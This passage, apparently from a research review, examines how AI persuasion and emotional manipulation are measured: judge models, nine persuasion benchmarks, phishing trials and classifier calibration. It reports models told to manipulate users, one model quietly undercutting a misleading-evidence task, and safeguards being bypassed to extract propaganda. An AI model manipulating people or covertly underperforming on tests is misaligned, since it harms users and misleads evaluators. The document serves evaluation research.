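The judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a second set of harder examples, and 30% of its flags were wrong. An earlier version of the judge had flagged every reply in this set, so the set provides little evidence about manipulation that both versions missed. The figures also combine all eight cues, so they would not show whether the judge recognises false promises much better than appeals to guilt.

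People found the harder examples difficult too. On a small sample, the experts' labels agreed only slightly with the judge's (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) and no better than chance with those of people without expertise (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's labels are closer to an expert understanding of manipulation, but an alpha of 0.15 is still weak agreement.

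If a judge often labels harmless replies as appeals to guilt, a real link between appealing to guilt and persuading people will look weaker than it is. The judge's errors may therefore partly explain why the relationship between cues and outcomes looks weak.

When another model played the user, the judge found cues in 64.5% of the replies from the model told to manipulate and in 22.3% of those from the model given only a goal. An evaluation that relied on simulated users would have reported more than twice the rate seen with real people.

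### Fear, guilt, blame and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues also compared outcomes between policy conversations with and without a particular cue. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned another group or raised doubts about people or institutions.

These are correlations, and nobody assigned the cues at random. The model may have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting. Suppose 100 people are open-minded about a policy and 100 are stubborn, and that 60% of the open-minded people and 20% of the stubborn ones change their minds whatever the model writes. Because resistance prompts more appeals to guilt, the model uses them with 20 of the open-minded people and 80 of the stubborn ones.

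| | Appeal to guilt | No appeal to guilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-minded people | 12 of 20 changed | 48 of 80 changed |
| Stubborn people | 16 of 80 changed | 4 of 20 changed |
| Everyone | 28 of 100 changed | 52 of 100 changed |

In this example, guilt appears to cut persuasion almost in half, although it has no effect. Criticising the media could also wrongly appear to increase persuasion if the model did it mainly with people who already distrusted the media, because those people may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

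The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests. They called a result significant if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Eight cues and four outcomes give up to 32 tests, although the study left out cues with too few examples. If no cue had any effect, 32 tests would produce about 1.6 significant results on average (32 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one would be about 81% if the tests were independent. The published correlations are revised figures, calculated after the team fixed an error in how it had filtered the data.

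The results are worth testing again, but they can't establish that fear and guilt backfire. Researchers could settle the question by giving everyone the same argument and adding an appeal to guilt for a randomly chosen half.

### What a cue count can get wrong

Scores from a grader that adds up emotional cues can overestimate or underestimate a reply's effect on people. The grader would score a reply full of fear and guilt high even if it only annoyed people, and a calm reply low even if it changed many minds. In the goal-only group, more than 91% of the policy replies contained none of the eight cues, yet 46% of the people who disagreed with the model changed sides, compared with 31% of those who read cards. Since tripling the cue rate made little difference, the few cues in these replies probably don't explain most of the gain over the cards.

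Graders may overrate some emotional texts and underrate others. A grader that reacts strongly to any sign of fear or guilt may overrate clumsy emotional appeals but underrate a text that blames a minority in measured language. Maligning a group is also an emotional tactic, and it was associated with more change in people. Which emotional cues a text uses may therefore matter more than whether it is emotional.

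Counting cues is still reasonable for finding attempts at manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself, even when it fails, because it undermines people's ability to reason. They also note that persuasion through honest evidence is usually benign, so a grader may be right to pass a calm, effective reply. But a cue count would be a poor way to match emotional and argumentative messages when measuring G, the gap in misses between them at equal effect.

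Other features of a text can predict its effect much better. In the political experiments described earlier, the number of factual claims predicted how persuasive each group of persuaders was. The claims did not have to be true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A grader that counted claims might estimate political persuasion fairly well, but it would give an honest encyclopaedia article a high score and an affectionate scam message a low one.

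### Nine automated tests and fifteen models

Many developers estimate a model's persuasiveness without human readers, either by having it try to persuade another model or by having a judge model score its text. If both kinds of test measured the same general ability, the same models should score highest on each.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model. In Subjective Opinion, the model argues for a social or political claim, and another model rates its own support for the claim before and after. In Rewrite Text, the model rewrites a human-written text to be more persuasive, and a small model trained on human judgements scores the result. Every test that needed a model as the target of persuasion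 used GPT-4.1-mini, and every test that needed a judge used GPT-4o.

The scales differed, so the researchers compared how the tests ranked the models. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ means adding up over all the models. Here is an invented example with five models.

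| Model | Rank on first test | Rank on second test | d | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 0.3. The two tests' rankings are weakly correlated, so the first would be a poor predictor of the second.

The real tests agreed slightly less than this. The average rho between pairs of tests was 0.25, leaving out one test that gave unstable results. With only 15 models, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Random noise explains little of the disagreement, since the two halves of each of the other eight tests ranked the models similarly. Correcting for noise raised the average only to 0.29.

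Most tests ranked the smallest models among the least persuasive. For the five most advanced models, which regulators worry about most, the tests' rankings were uncorrelated on average (mean rho = 0.00), so the choice of test largely determined which model looked most persuasive.

Even the limited agreement came partly from the models' general ability. Models that did better on ordinary tests of knowledge and following instructions clearly ranked higher on five of the eight tests. After Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that general ability could predict, the average rho fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

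### Unable or unwilling

Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused task as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, in which a model tries to trick another model into saying a secret word, so it ranked last on that test. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average rho from 0.25 to 0.34.

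Some models refused indirectly. In False Claim, a model has to write misleading evidence to convince another model of a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which made it look harmless on the main score. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, it misled the other model 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

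The disagreement was greatest on manipulative tasks. The five tests of rational persuasion correlated with one another at an average rho of 0.56. The three tests of manipulation averaged 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational tests, so a model could rank near the top on one kind of task and near the bottom on the other, as Claude Fable 5.1 did.

This split is only suggestive. The 0.03 is an average of three correlations. The researchers also tried 18 ways of grouping the tests, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. The gap between the two kinds of test shrank by about two-thirds when they accounted for either refusals or general ability. One test counted as rational, Benign Request, also offered the model a list of manipulative strategies.

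Kowal, Timm and colleagues, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A safety test that scored refusals as zero would rank Gemini 3 Pro as the most persuasive of these models on extreme topics, even if the others could write more effective propaganda once someone had bypassed their safeguards.

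In seven of the nine tests the audience was a model, so even perfect agreement among the tests would not have shown that they predict effects on people. But tests that rank the same models so differently can't all be good measures of the same general ability to persuade. A red-team report that gives a single persuasion score therefore needs to state the task and how the grader treated refusals.

### Ratings and changes of mind

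The tests above score models. To judge individual messages, a grader has to estimate how persuasive each text is, and researchers have checked such estimates against two kinds of human evidence. In some studies, people say which text is more persuasive, though their answers may not reliably predict whether it would persuade them. In others, people report whether their own view changed.

Anthropic measured how arguments change people's views in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a report from April 2024. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favor, and rated their support again. The study had 3,832 participants and 56 claims on subjects where few people have fixed views, such as rules for space exploration. Anthropic also tried to automate the procedure by having models assess the arguments.

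In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) developed a way to steer a model through different argument structures and subtopics, and used GPT-5-mini to rate the results. To check the ratings, they asked 288 people to choose between pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a change of mind as evidence of an effect on people. Its judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored real conversations from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView.

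| Study | What people did | Did the judge see their reaction? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Rated their own support before and after reading | No | Scores "did not correlate well" with people's |
| Bamberger and colleagues | Chose between two arguments | No | Judge matched the majority on 72% of pairs |
| Dementaviciute and colleagues | Compared two written justifications | No | Judge matched 77% of people's verdicts |
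| Han and colleagues | Marked replies that changed their view | Yes | AUC of 96% |

Anthropic suggested that its models may have done poorly because they favoured their own arguments, agreed too readily with whatever they read, or lacked the social understanding that the task requires. The human scores were also noisy. Only three people rated each argument, and most people's views moved by one point or not at all, so even an excellent judge's scores might have correlated poorly with the human ones. The models were from the Claude 3 generation or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

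The same study found that prompts for logic and evidence, even invented evidence, produced more persuasive arguments than a prompt for rhetorical and emotional language. But the emotional prompt also included instructions to appeal to logic and credibility, so the study did not test emotion alone.

Bamberger and colleagues' judge matched the majority of human raters on 72% of pairs, which is only slightly better than one more human rater would do. Two people agreed with each other on just 56% of pairs, but matching a majority is easier than matching one person, because a majority averages out individual quirks. At that rate of agreement, a typical person would match the majority at most about two-thirds of the time. The judge's 72% also comes from only 50 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of about 12 points.

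These arguments all took the same side on one topic, and the researchers varied the arguments' structure and content but not how emotional they were. A judge could agree closely with people on such pairs and still misjudge the effect of guilt or affection.

### Reading the reaction

The 96% for Ψ-Bench, the best result in the table, means that the judge nearly always scored successful conversations above unsuccessful ones. But the judge was instructed to analyse the original poster's responses throughout the conversation, so it could see the outcome if the poster wrote, for example, "You're right, I hadn't thought of that". The 96% may therefore overstate how well the judge predicts outcomes it hasn't seen.

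Two other scores from the same judge give a better idea of how well it could predict persuasion. The AUC was 77% for its score of the general quality of the persuader's arguments and 75% for its score of how well they suited the particular person. The judge was instructed to focus on the persuader for these scores, but it could still see the poster's replies, so even these figures may be too high.

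Han and colleagues also removed the poster's last message and had a model write a replacement based on a profile of that person. The judge's AUC on the altered conversations fell to 67%, or 61% when the model had no profile. This fits the poor results that Chen, Chen and Li got on the same forum with models that saw only the persuader's reply.

Models that simulate readers give in to persuasion too easily, so Han and colleagues added an instruction to each profile telling the simulated person to hold their ground. The strength of that instruction partly determines how persuasive a persuader appears. In a small check, five people had 50 conversations with a persuader model, which then had the same debates with simulated versions of them. The judge's scores for the effect on the real people and on their simulated versions correlated at only about 0.45. The judge produced both sets of scores,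 so the check did not measure whether the five people had changed their minds.

A judge that screens messages to warn people about scams has to predict how they will react. A reply such as "I've just sent the transfer" is strong evidence that a scammer's message has worked, but by then it is too late for a warning to prevent the transfer.

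## Tying classifiers to measured effects on people

Researchers could train classifiers on outcome-based labels instead of a judge's guesses. These labels record how many more people believed a claim, clicked a link or sent money after reading a message. Nobody seems to have published a classifier of emotional manipulation built this way, but studies of phishing, advertising and chatbots have tested most parts of the method.

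### From experiment to label

The method has six steps:

1. Researchers collect messages that use different tactics, such as guilt, affection, false promises and plain argument, along with honest messages that look similar.
2. They randomly assign volunteers to read one of the messages or a control text. An ethics committee limits what the messages may ask for, and the researchers explain any deception afterwards.
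3. They measure a belief or an action, ideally both straight away and some weeks later.
4. They estimate the effect of each message.
5. They train a classifier to predict the effect from the text, or adjust the scores of an existing classifier.
6. They test the classifier on new messages and new groups of people.

The formula for the fourth step is

effect of message i = average outcome among readers of message i − average outcome in the control group

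Suppose 18% of people install an app after a plain request, and 23% do so after a request that makes them feel guilty. The guilt raises the installation rate by 5 percentage points. Without the control group, which got the plain request, researchers might attribute all 23% to the guilt-inducing request.

The label describes a message's effect on a particular action by a particular audience. A message that gets 5% more students to install a free app may have no effect on whether pensioners send money. The final test should therefore include people unlike those in the experiment. It should also include tactics that were missing from the training data, because a classifier trained to recognise appeals to guilt may still miss flattery.

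### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predictions are right on average. If it predicts that each message in a group will raise payments by 5 points, the average rise should be about 5 points. The table shows results for a hypothetical classifier tested on equal numbers of emotional and argumentative messages.

| Predicted effect (points) | Measured effect, all messages | Emotional messages | Argumentative messages |
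| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 7 |

The classifier looks perfect if we combine the two kinds of message, but it underrates every group of emotional messages. An operator who flagged messages with a predicted effect of at least 5 points would miss the emotional messages in the top row, although their real effect is 5 points. Researchers could correct this by adjusting the scores of emotional and argumentative messages separately.

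Existing classifiers need calibration for a simpler reason too. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. On average the models were 94% confident in their verdicts but right only 74% of the time. Hu corrected much of this with temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a number T:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)), where z = log(old score / (1 − old score))

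With temperature scaling at T = 3, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73, and a score of 0.5 stays the same. Fitting one T for each model cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between a third and a sixth of its original size. But it changed none of the verdicts, because every score stays on the same side of 0.5. The scores also stay in the same order, so a model that scores an affectionate scam below a harmless joke will still do so after scaling.

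Hu's reference labels also came from existing benchmarks. A model can be well calibrated to those labels and still be wrong about how a message affects people.

### Why asking readers is not enough

Asking people how persuasive messages are costs much less than measuring the messages' effects. Designers of health campaigns often choose advertisements this way. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* reports a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes across 40 cases, and concludes that the ratings are useful.

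The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected that this correlation doesn't show which message works best, which is what a campaign needs to know. Suppose smokers who already plan to quit rate every anti-smoking advertisement 8 out of 10 and later quit, while committed smokers rate every advertisement 3 and keep smoking. The ratings would perfectly predict who quits, even if none of the advertisements had any effect. To find the best message, a campaign has to compare messages rather than people.

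In 2018, O'Keefe compared ratings with measured persuasion for 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in only 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between ratings and measured persuasion was −0.05, or practically zero.

Other researchers disagree. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing and cites a trial by Ma and colleagues as evidence against the critics. In that trial, 1,514 American teenagers watched either real anti-vaping advertisements or neutral videos over three weeks. The advertisements got higher ratings, and the teenagers who watched them ended up less open to vaping.

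I don't think this answers O'Keefe, because telling an advertisement from a neutral video is an easy test. The trial also compared advertisements about health with advertisements about addiction. Teenagers rated the health ones significantly higher, but their openness to vaping afterwards was almost the same (2.16 and 2.21 on a four-point scale), and that small difference could easily be due to chance.

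A more promising method is to randomly assign people to see a message and then ask them about themselves. Researchers can measure the message's effect by comparing answers to *Would you invest in this fund?* with a control group's, whereas asking *Is this message persuasive?* does not measure it. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Researchers could therefore often measure intentions instead of waiting for actions. But this may not work everywhere, because in the petition experiments described earlier, the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

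### Phishing emails and the Phish Scale

Phishing research already links features of a text to what people do. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks. Nobody can click a link they never received, so the click rate is an estimate of the email's effect.

Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argued in *A Phish Scale* that employers should expect click rates to vary with how hard a phishing email is to detect. All three worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now publishes instructions for rating this difficulty, the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023). The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, from spelling mistakes to threats. A rater counts every instance and labels the total "few" (up to 8), "some" (9 to 14) or "many" (15 or more).

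The rater then judges how well the email's story fits the recipients' work:

premise alignment = E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 − E5

Each element gets an even-numbered score from 0 to 8. The first four cover whether the email imitates a workplace process, is relevant to the recipient's job, fits current events, and makes people worry about what will happen if they don't click. The fifth covers relevant training or warnings. A total of 10 or less means the premise is weak, 11 to 17 means it is medium, and 18 or more means it is strong. Emails with few cues and a strong premise are the hardest to detect.

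Emotion can raise or lower an email's difficulty rating. Threats, time pressure and pleas for people in need all count as cues, and an email with more cues is rated easier to detect. For example, an email with seven cues and a medium premise is rated "very difficult". Adding a plea for a sick child and a deadline brings it to nine cues and lowers the rating to "moderately difficult", even if the plea gets more people to click. Worry about not clicking raises the premise score and so the difficulty. Dawkins and Jacobs acknowledge that a cue may alert people or compel them to click, but it adds to the count either way.

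Rozema and Davis (2025) ran the largest test of the scale in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly sending one of 19 emails to each of 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The scale therefore predicts average click rates, but difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked. With only 19 emails, a few unusually effective ones could account for much of the difference between levels.

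The bigger limitation for emotional manipulation is that the company asked the researchers to leave out very distressing emails, such as fake family emergencies. The request was reasonable, but it means the test didn't measure how well the scale works on the most emotional phishing, and a classifier trained on the results would have no examples of it.

Success rates can vary far more between single emails than between the three difficulty levels. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports on ten fake emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Some emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others about 30%. Over half the employees clicked at least once. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of another workforce, 32% of 14,733 employees did. Susceptibility to phishing evidently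 extends beyond a small gullible minority, so it makes sense to study the messages as well as the people.

### Phishing trials with older adults

In a study published in 2019, Tian Lin and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 100 younger and 58 older internet users every day for three weeks. About 43% clicked on at least one, and older women were the most susceptible group. Older users were also less aware of how susceptible they were, which is another reason not to rely on what people say about themselves.

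More recent trials have tested more realistic frauds. In 2023, Lei Yu and colleagues reported a trial in which a fake government agency contacted 644 older Americans by post, email and phone. About 16% engaged without showing suspicion. In 2025, Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen sent phishing emails written by AI models to 108 older volunteers, and 11% clicked. These trials show that researchers can safely imitate some frauds against vulnerable people. They weren't designed to compare emotional and factual versions of the same message, so they can't supply the labels we need.

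The test setting also affects the results. According to *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, studies that send people fake emails without their knowledge consistently find that vulnerability rises with age, while laboratory tests give mixed results. In one laboratory task, older people were better at identifying phishing. People told to look for fraud are presumably more careful than people reading their email as usual.

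### Classifiers and a four-week trial at OpenAI and MIT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI built 25 automatic classifiers to detect signs such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence, and ran them on more than three million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

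In the accompanying trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. A classifier that treated every intimate conversation as a sign of growing dependence would have been wrong here, which is a good reason to measure outcomes.

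People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on average. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial randomised the kind of conversation, not particular replies, so it couldn't isolate the effect of a chatbot pleading with someone to stay. To measure that, researchers would have to randomise the pleas themselves, as De Freitas and colleagues did for a single goodbye, and follow people for weeks.

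### The cost of measuring each message

The main practical problem is the number of people required. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise in compliance from 18% to 23%,

n = 7.85 × (0.148 + 0.177) / 0.05² ≈ 1,020

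Testing 500 messages with one shared control group would take about 511,000 people. At $3 per person, that would cost about $1.5 million. Researchers can avoid most of this cost by pooling messages that use the same tactic. With ten tactics, 50 messages per tactic and 1,020 people per tactic, they would need about 11,200 people, including the control group, at a cost of about $34,000. Only about 20 people would read each message, but the estimate of each tactic's average effect would be fairly precise.

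However, a tactic's average effect is a poor guide to how the next message that uses it will perform. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, analysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or how severe to make a threat. The better option usually had only a small advantage, with a typical correlation of about 0.10. They also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which the results of new studies would probably fall. These typically included both positive and negative values, so the option that was better on average could easily be worse the next time. Specifying the circumstances in more detail didn't resolve this uncertainty.

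If researchers gave every guilt appeal the same label, the classifier would learn to detect guilt and would know nothing about which guilt appeals work. A compromise is to combine each message's own result with the average for its tactic:

estimate = w × message's result + (1 − w) × tactic's average

w = (variance of true effects) / (variance of true effects + squared standard error)

Suppose guilt appeals raise compliance by 5 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a test of one message on 100 readers, compliance rises by 15 points, with a standard error of about 4. The weight on that result is then w = 25 / (25 + 16), or about 0.61, and the estimate of the message's true effect is about 11 points. With 20 readers, the standard error would be about 9 and the estimate about 7, because a result from fewer people gets less weight.

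### Forecasting experiments with language models

Language models might reduce the cost further by predicting an experiment's results before anyone runs it. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on about 105,000 Americans. The forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

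This impressive result doesn't show that a model can replace the volunteers. GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. It was also less accurate on very large studies that compared many interventions with the same goal, which are more like choosing between two versions of a scam. Models' poor results at identifying which ChangeMyView replies changed someone's mind also suggest that they struggle with this kind of comparison. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

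The safest use of forecasts is to stretch a small experiment. Researchers could forecast the effects of 1,000 messages, test a random 50 on people, and correct the average:

corrected average = average forecast for all messages + average of (measured − forecast) for the tested messages

If the forecasts average 6 points and the measured effects average 3 points below their forecasts, the corrected average is 3 points. Researchers should calculate this correction separately for emotional and argumentative messages. Otherwise, if a model underestimates the effects of emotional messages, its forecasts would pass that bias to the classifier, and the experiment would do little to correct it.

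### Harms that researchers can't cause

Researchers can't ethically test which messages make people hand over their savings or join a violent group, so they have to use proxies, such as a small donation, an imaginary investment or the harmless app in the romance-baiting trial. With a good proxy, the messages rank in the same order of effectiveness as they would for the real harm, even if the effects are much smaller. This may not hold, because someone who installs an app as a favour may still refuse to send $10,000.

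Ethical limits can also bias the classifier. If ethics committees allow scams that rely on factual claims but reject the most frightening or affectionate ones, the training data will understate the effect of emotion. Reports from real victims could fill some of this gap because they show which tactics appear in successful frauds, but they usually don't show how many people ignored the same message.

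An operator could also test a way to reduce harm by randomly showing a warning beside some suspicious messages and comparing how many people in each group go on to pay. The difference would measure the harm that the warning prevents, and nobody would have to write a scam. The experiment is ethical only while it is unclear whether the warning helps, and the operator should still block obvious fraud for everyone.

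Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If a message raises compliance by 20 points among the loneliest 5% of readers and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is 1 point. Detecting a rise in compliance from 18% to 19% would take about 23,700 people per group. If researchers recruited only very lonely people, the rise would be from 18% to 38%, and about 75 people per group would be enough. But these are also the people an ethics committee would most want to protect.

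Different groups may respond to different tactics. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* cites a study in which younger people were more susceptible to appeals to authority and scarcity, and older people to appeals based on liking and returning favours. If researchers recruited mostly young people, a classifier trained on the results could treat friendliness as harmless. Results may not transfer between countries either, so operators should test the classifier in each country where they plan to use it.

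When to measure an effect should depend on the type of harm. Changes in political opinion often fade within months, and a classifier trained on immediate effects would exaggerate their importance. A bank transfer stands even if the victim regrets it an hour later. Dependence may take weeks to appear, so an immediate measurement would miss it.

### False alarms on grief, testimony and charity

A classifier that learned to flag emotionally moving messages could flag a widow's post about her husband, a survivor's testimony, a charity appeal, or a friend's message in a support group saying "you can tell me anything." Flagging these would hurt people who are already having a hard time.

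In Hu's results, the six general models' false alarm rates ranged from about 10% to 85%. Two models flagged a post in which someone described coming out to their parents as the hardest and most freeing thing they had ever done. The most recent model tested, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. Some of the harmless items were chosen to look suspicious, so false alarm rates on ordinary messages should be lower.

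Hu doesn't report separate false alarm rates for grief, testimony, charity appeals or emotional support, and I know of no good published figures for them. Collecting them would be easy because it requires no experiments on people. If a classifier flagged none of 300 randomly chosen condolence messages, we could be 95% confident that its false alarm rate on such messages was below about 1%.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the cost of a miss. Hu uses the formula

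cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of messages that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B had a false alarm rate of 9.8% and missed 54.1% of harmful items. Qwen2.5-32B had a false alarm rate of 18.6% and missed only 8.7%. If 1% of messages are harmful, Qwen is the better choice only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% are harmful, a miss has to be less than twice as bad. The stricter model may therefore suit a queue of reported messages but not everyone's private mail.

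Human review can help with uncertain cases. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model had the lowest confidence, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. This works only if a model's confidence is low when it is wrong. If a model labeled an affectionate scam harmless with high confidence, the scam would not be sent to a reviewer.

### Weighing effect, intent and deception

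A message can affect people strongly without harming them. In the donation experiment described earlier, AI persuaded people to give much more to Save the Children than human canvassers did, and few would want a classifier to block those messages. So the operator also has to consider what a message gets people to do and whether the sender is deceiving them.

For fraud, one could estimate

expected harm per reader = rise in the share who pay × chance that the message is fraudulent × typical loss

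and block a message if this is greater than

cost of blocking = chance that the message is honest × cost of blocking an honest message

The table uses invented figures and puts the cost of blocking an honest message at $5.

| Message | Rise in share who pay | Chance of fraud | Typical loss | Expected harm | Cost of blocking | Block? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal from a known charity | 20 points | 1% | $20 | $0.04 | $4.95 | No |
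| Plea for help with a medical bill | 10 points | 5% | $200 | $1.00 | $4.75 | No |
| Clumsy investment scam | 0.1 points | 99% | $2,000 | $1.98 | $0.05 | Yes |
| Message about the secret fund | 5 points | 90% | $2,000 | $90.00 | $0.50 | Yes |

The charity appeal has the strongest effect and causes the least expected harm. The clumsy scam hardly works, but blocking it does almost no harm because it is almost certainly fraudulent. A mistake about a message's effect therefore matters most when it is unclear whether the message is fraudulent.

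The text alone often won't show how likely a message is to be a lie. A fake plea for a sick child can match a real one word for word. The operator may need to check where the link leads, how old the account is, whether the charity is registered, or whether the sender has told the same story to 50 other people. Measured effects can help a classifier estimate how dangerous a message would be if it were a lie, but they can't establish whether it is a lie.

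The rule works less well when the sender is sincere. Someone who spreads fear of a minority may believe every word, and a possessive partner may really be in love. Neither is necessarily deceiving anyone, and it is hard to judge how serious the harm is. Experiments can inform that judgment, but operators would still have to decide how much fear or isolation to tolerate before they set a threshold.
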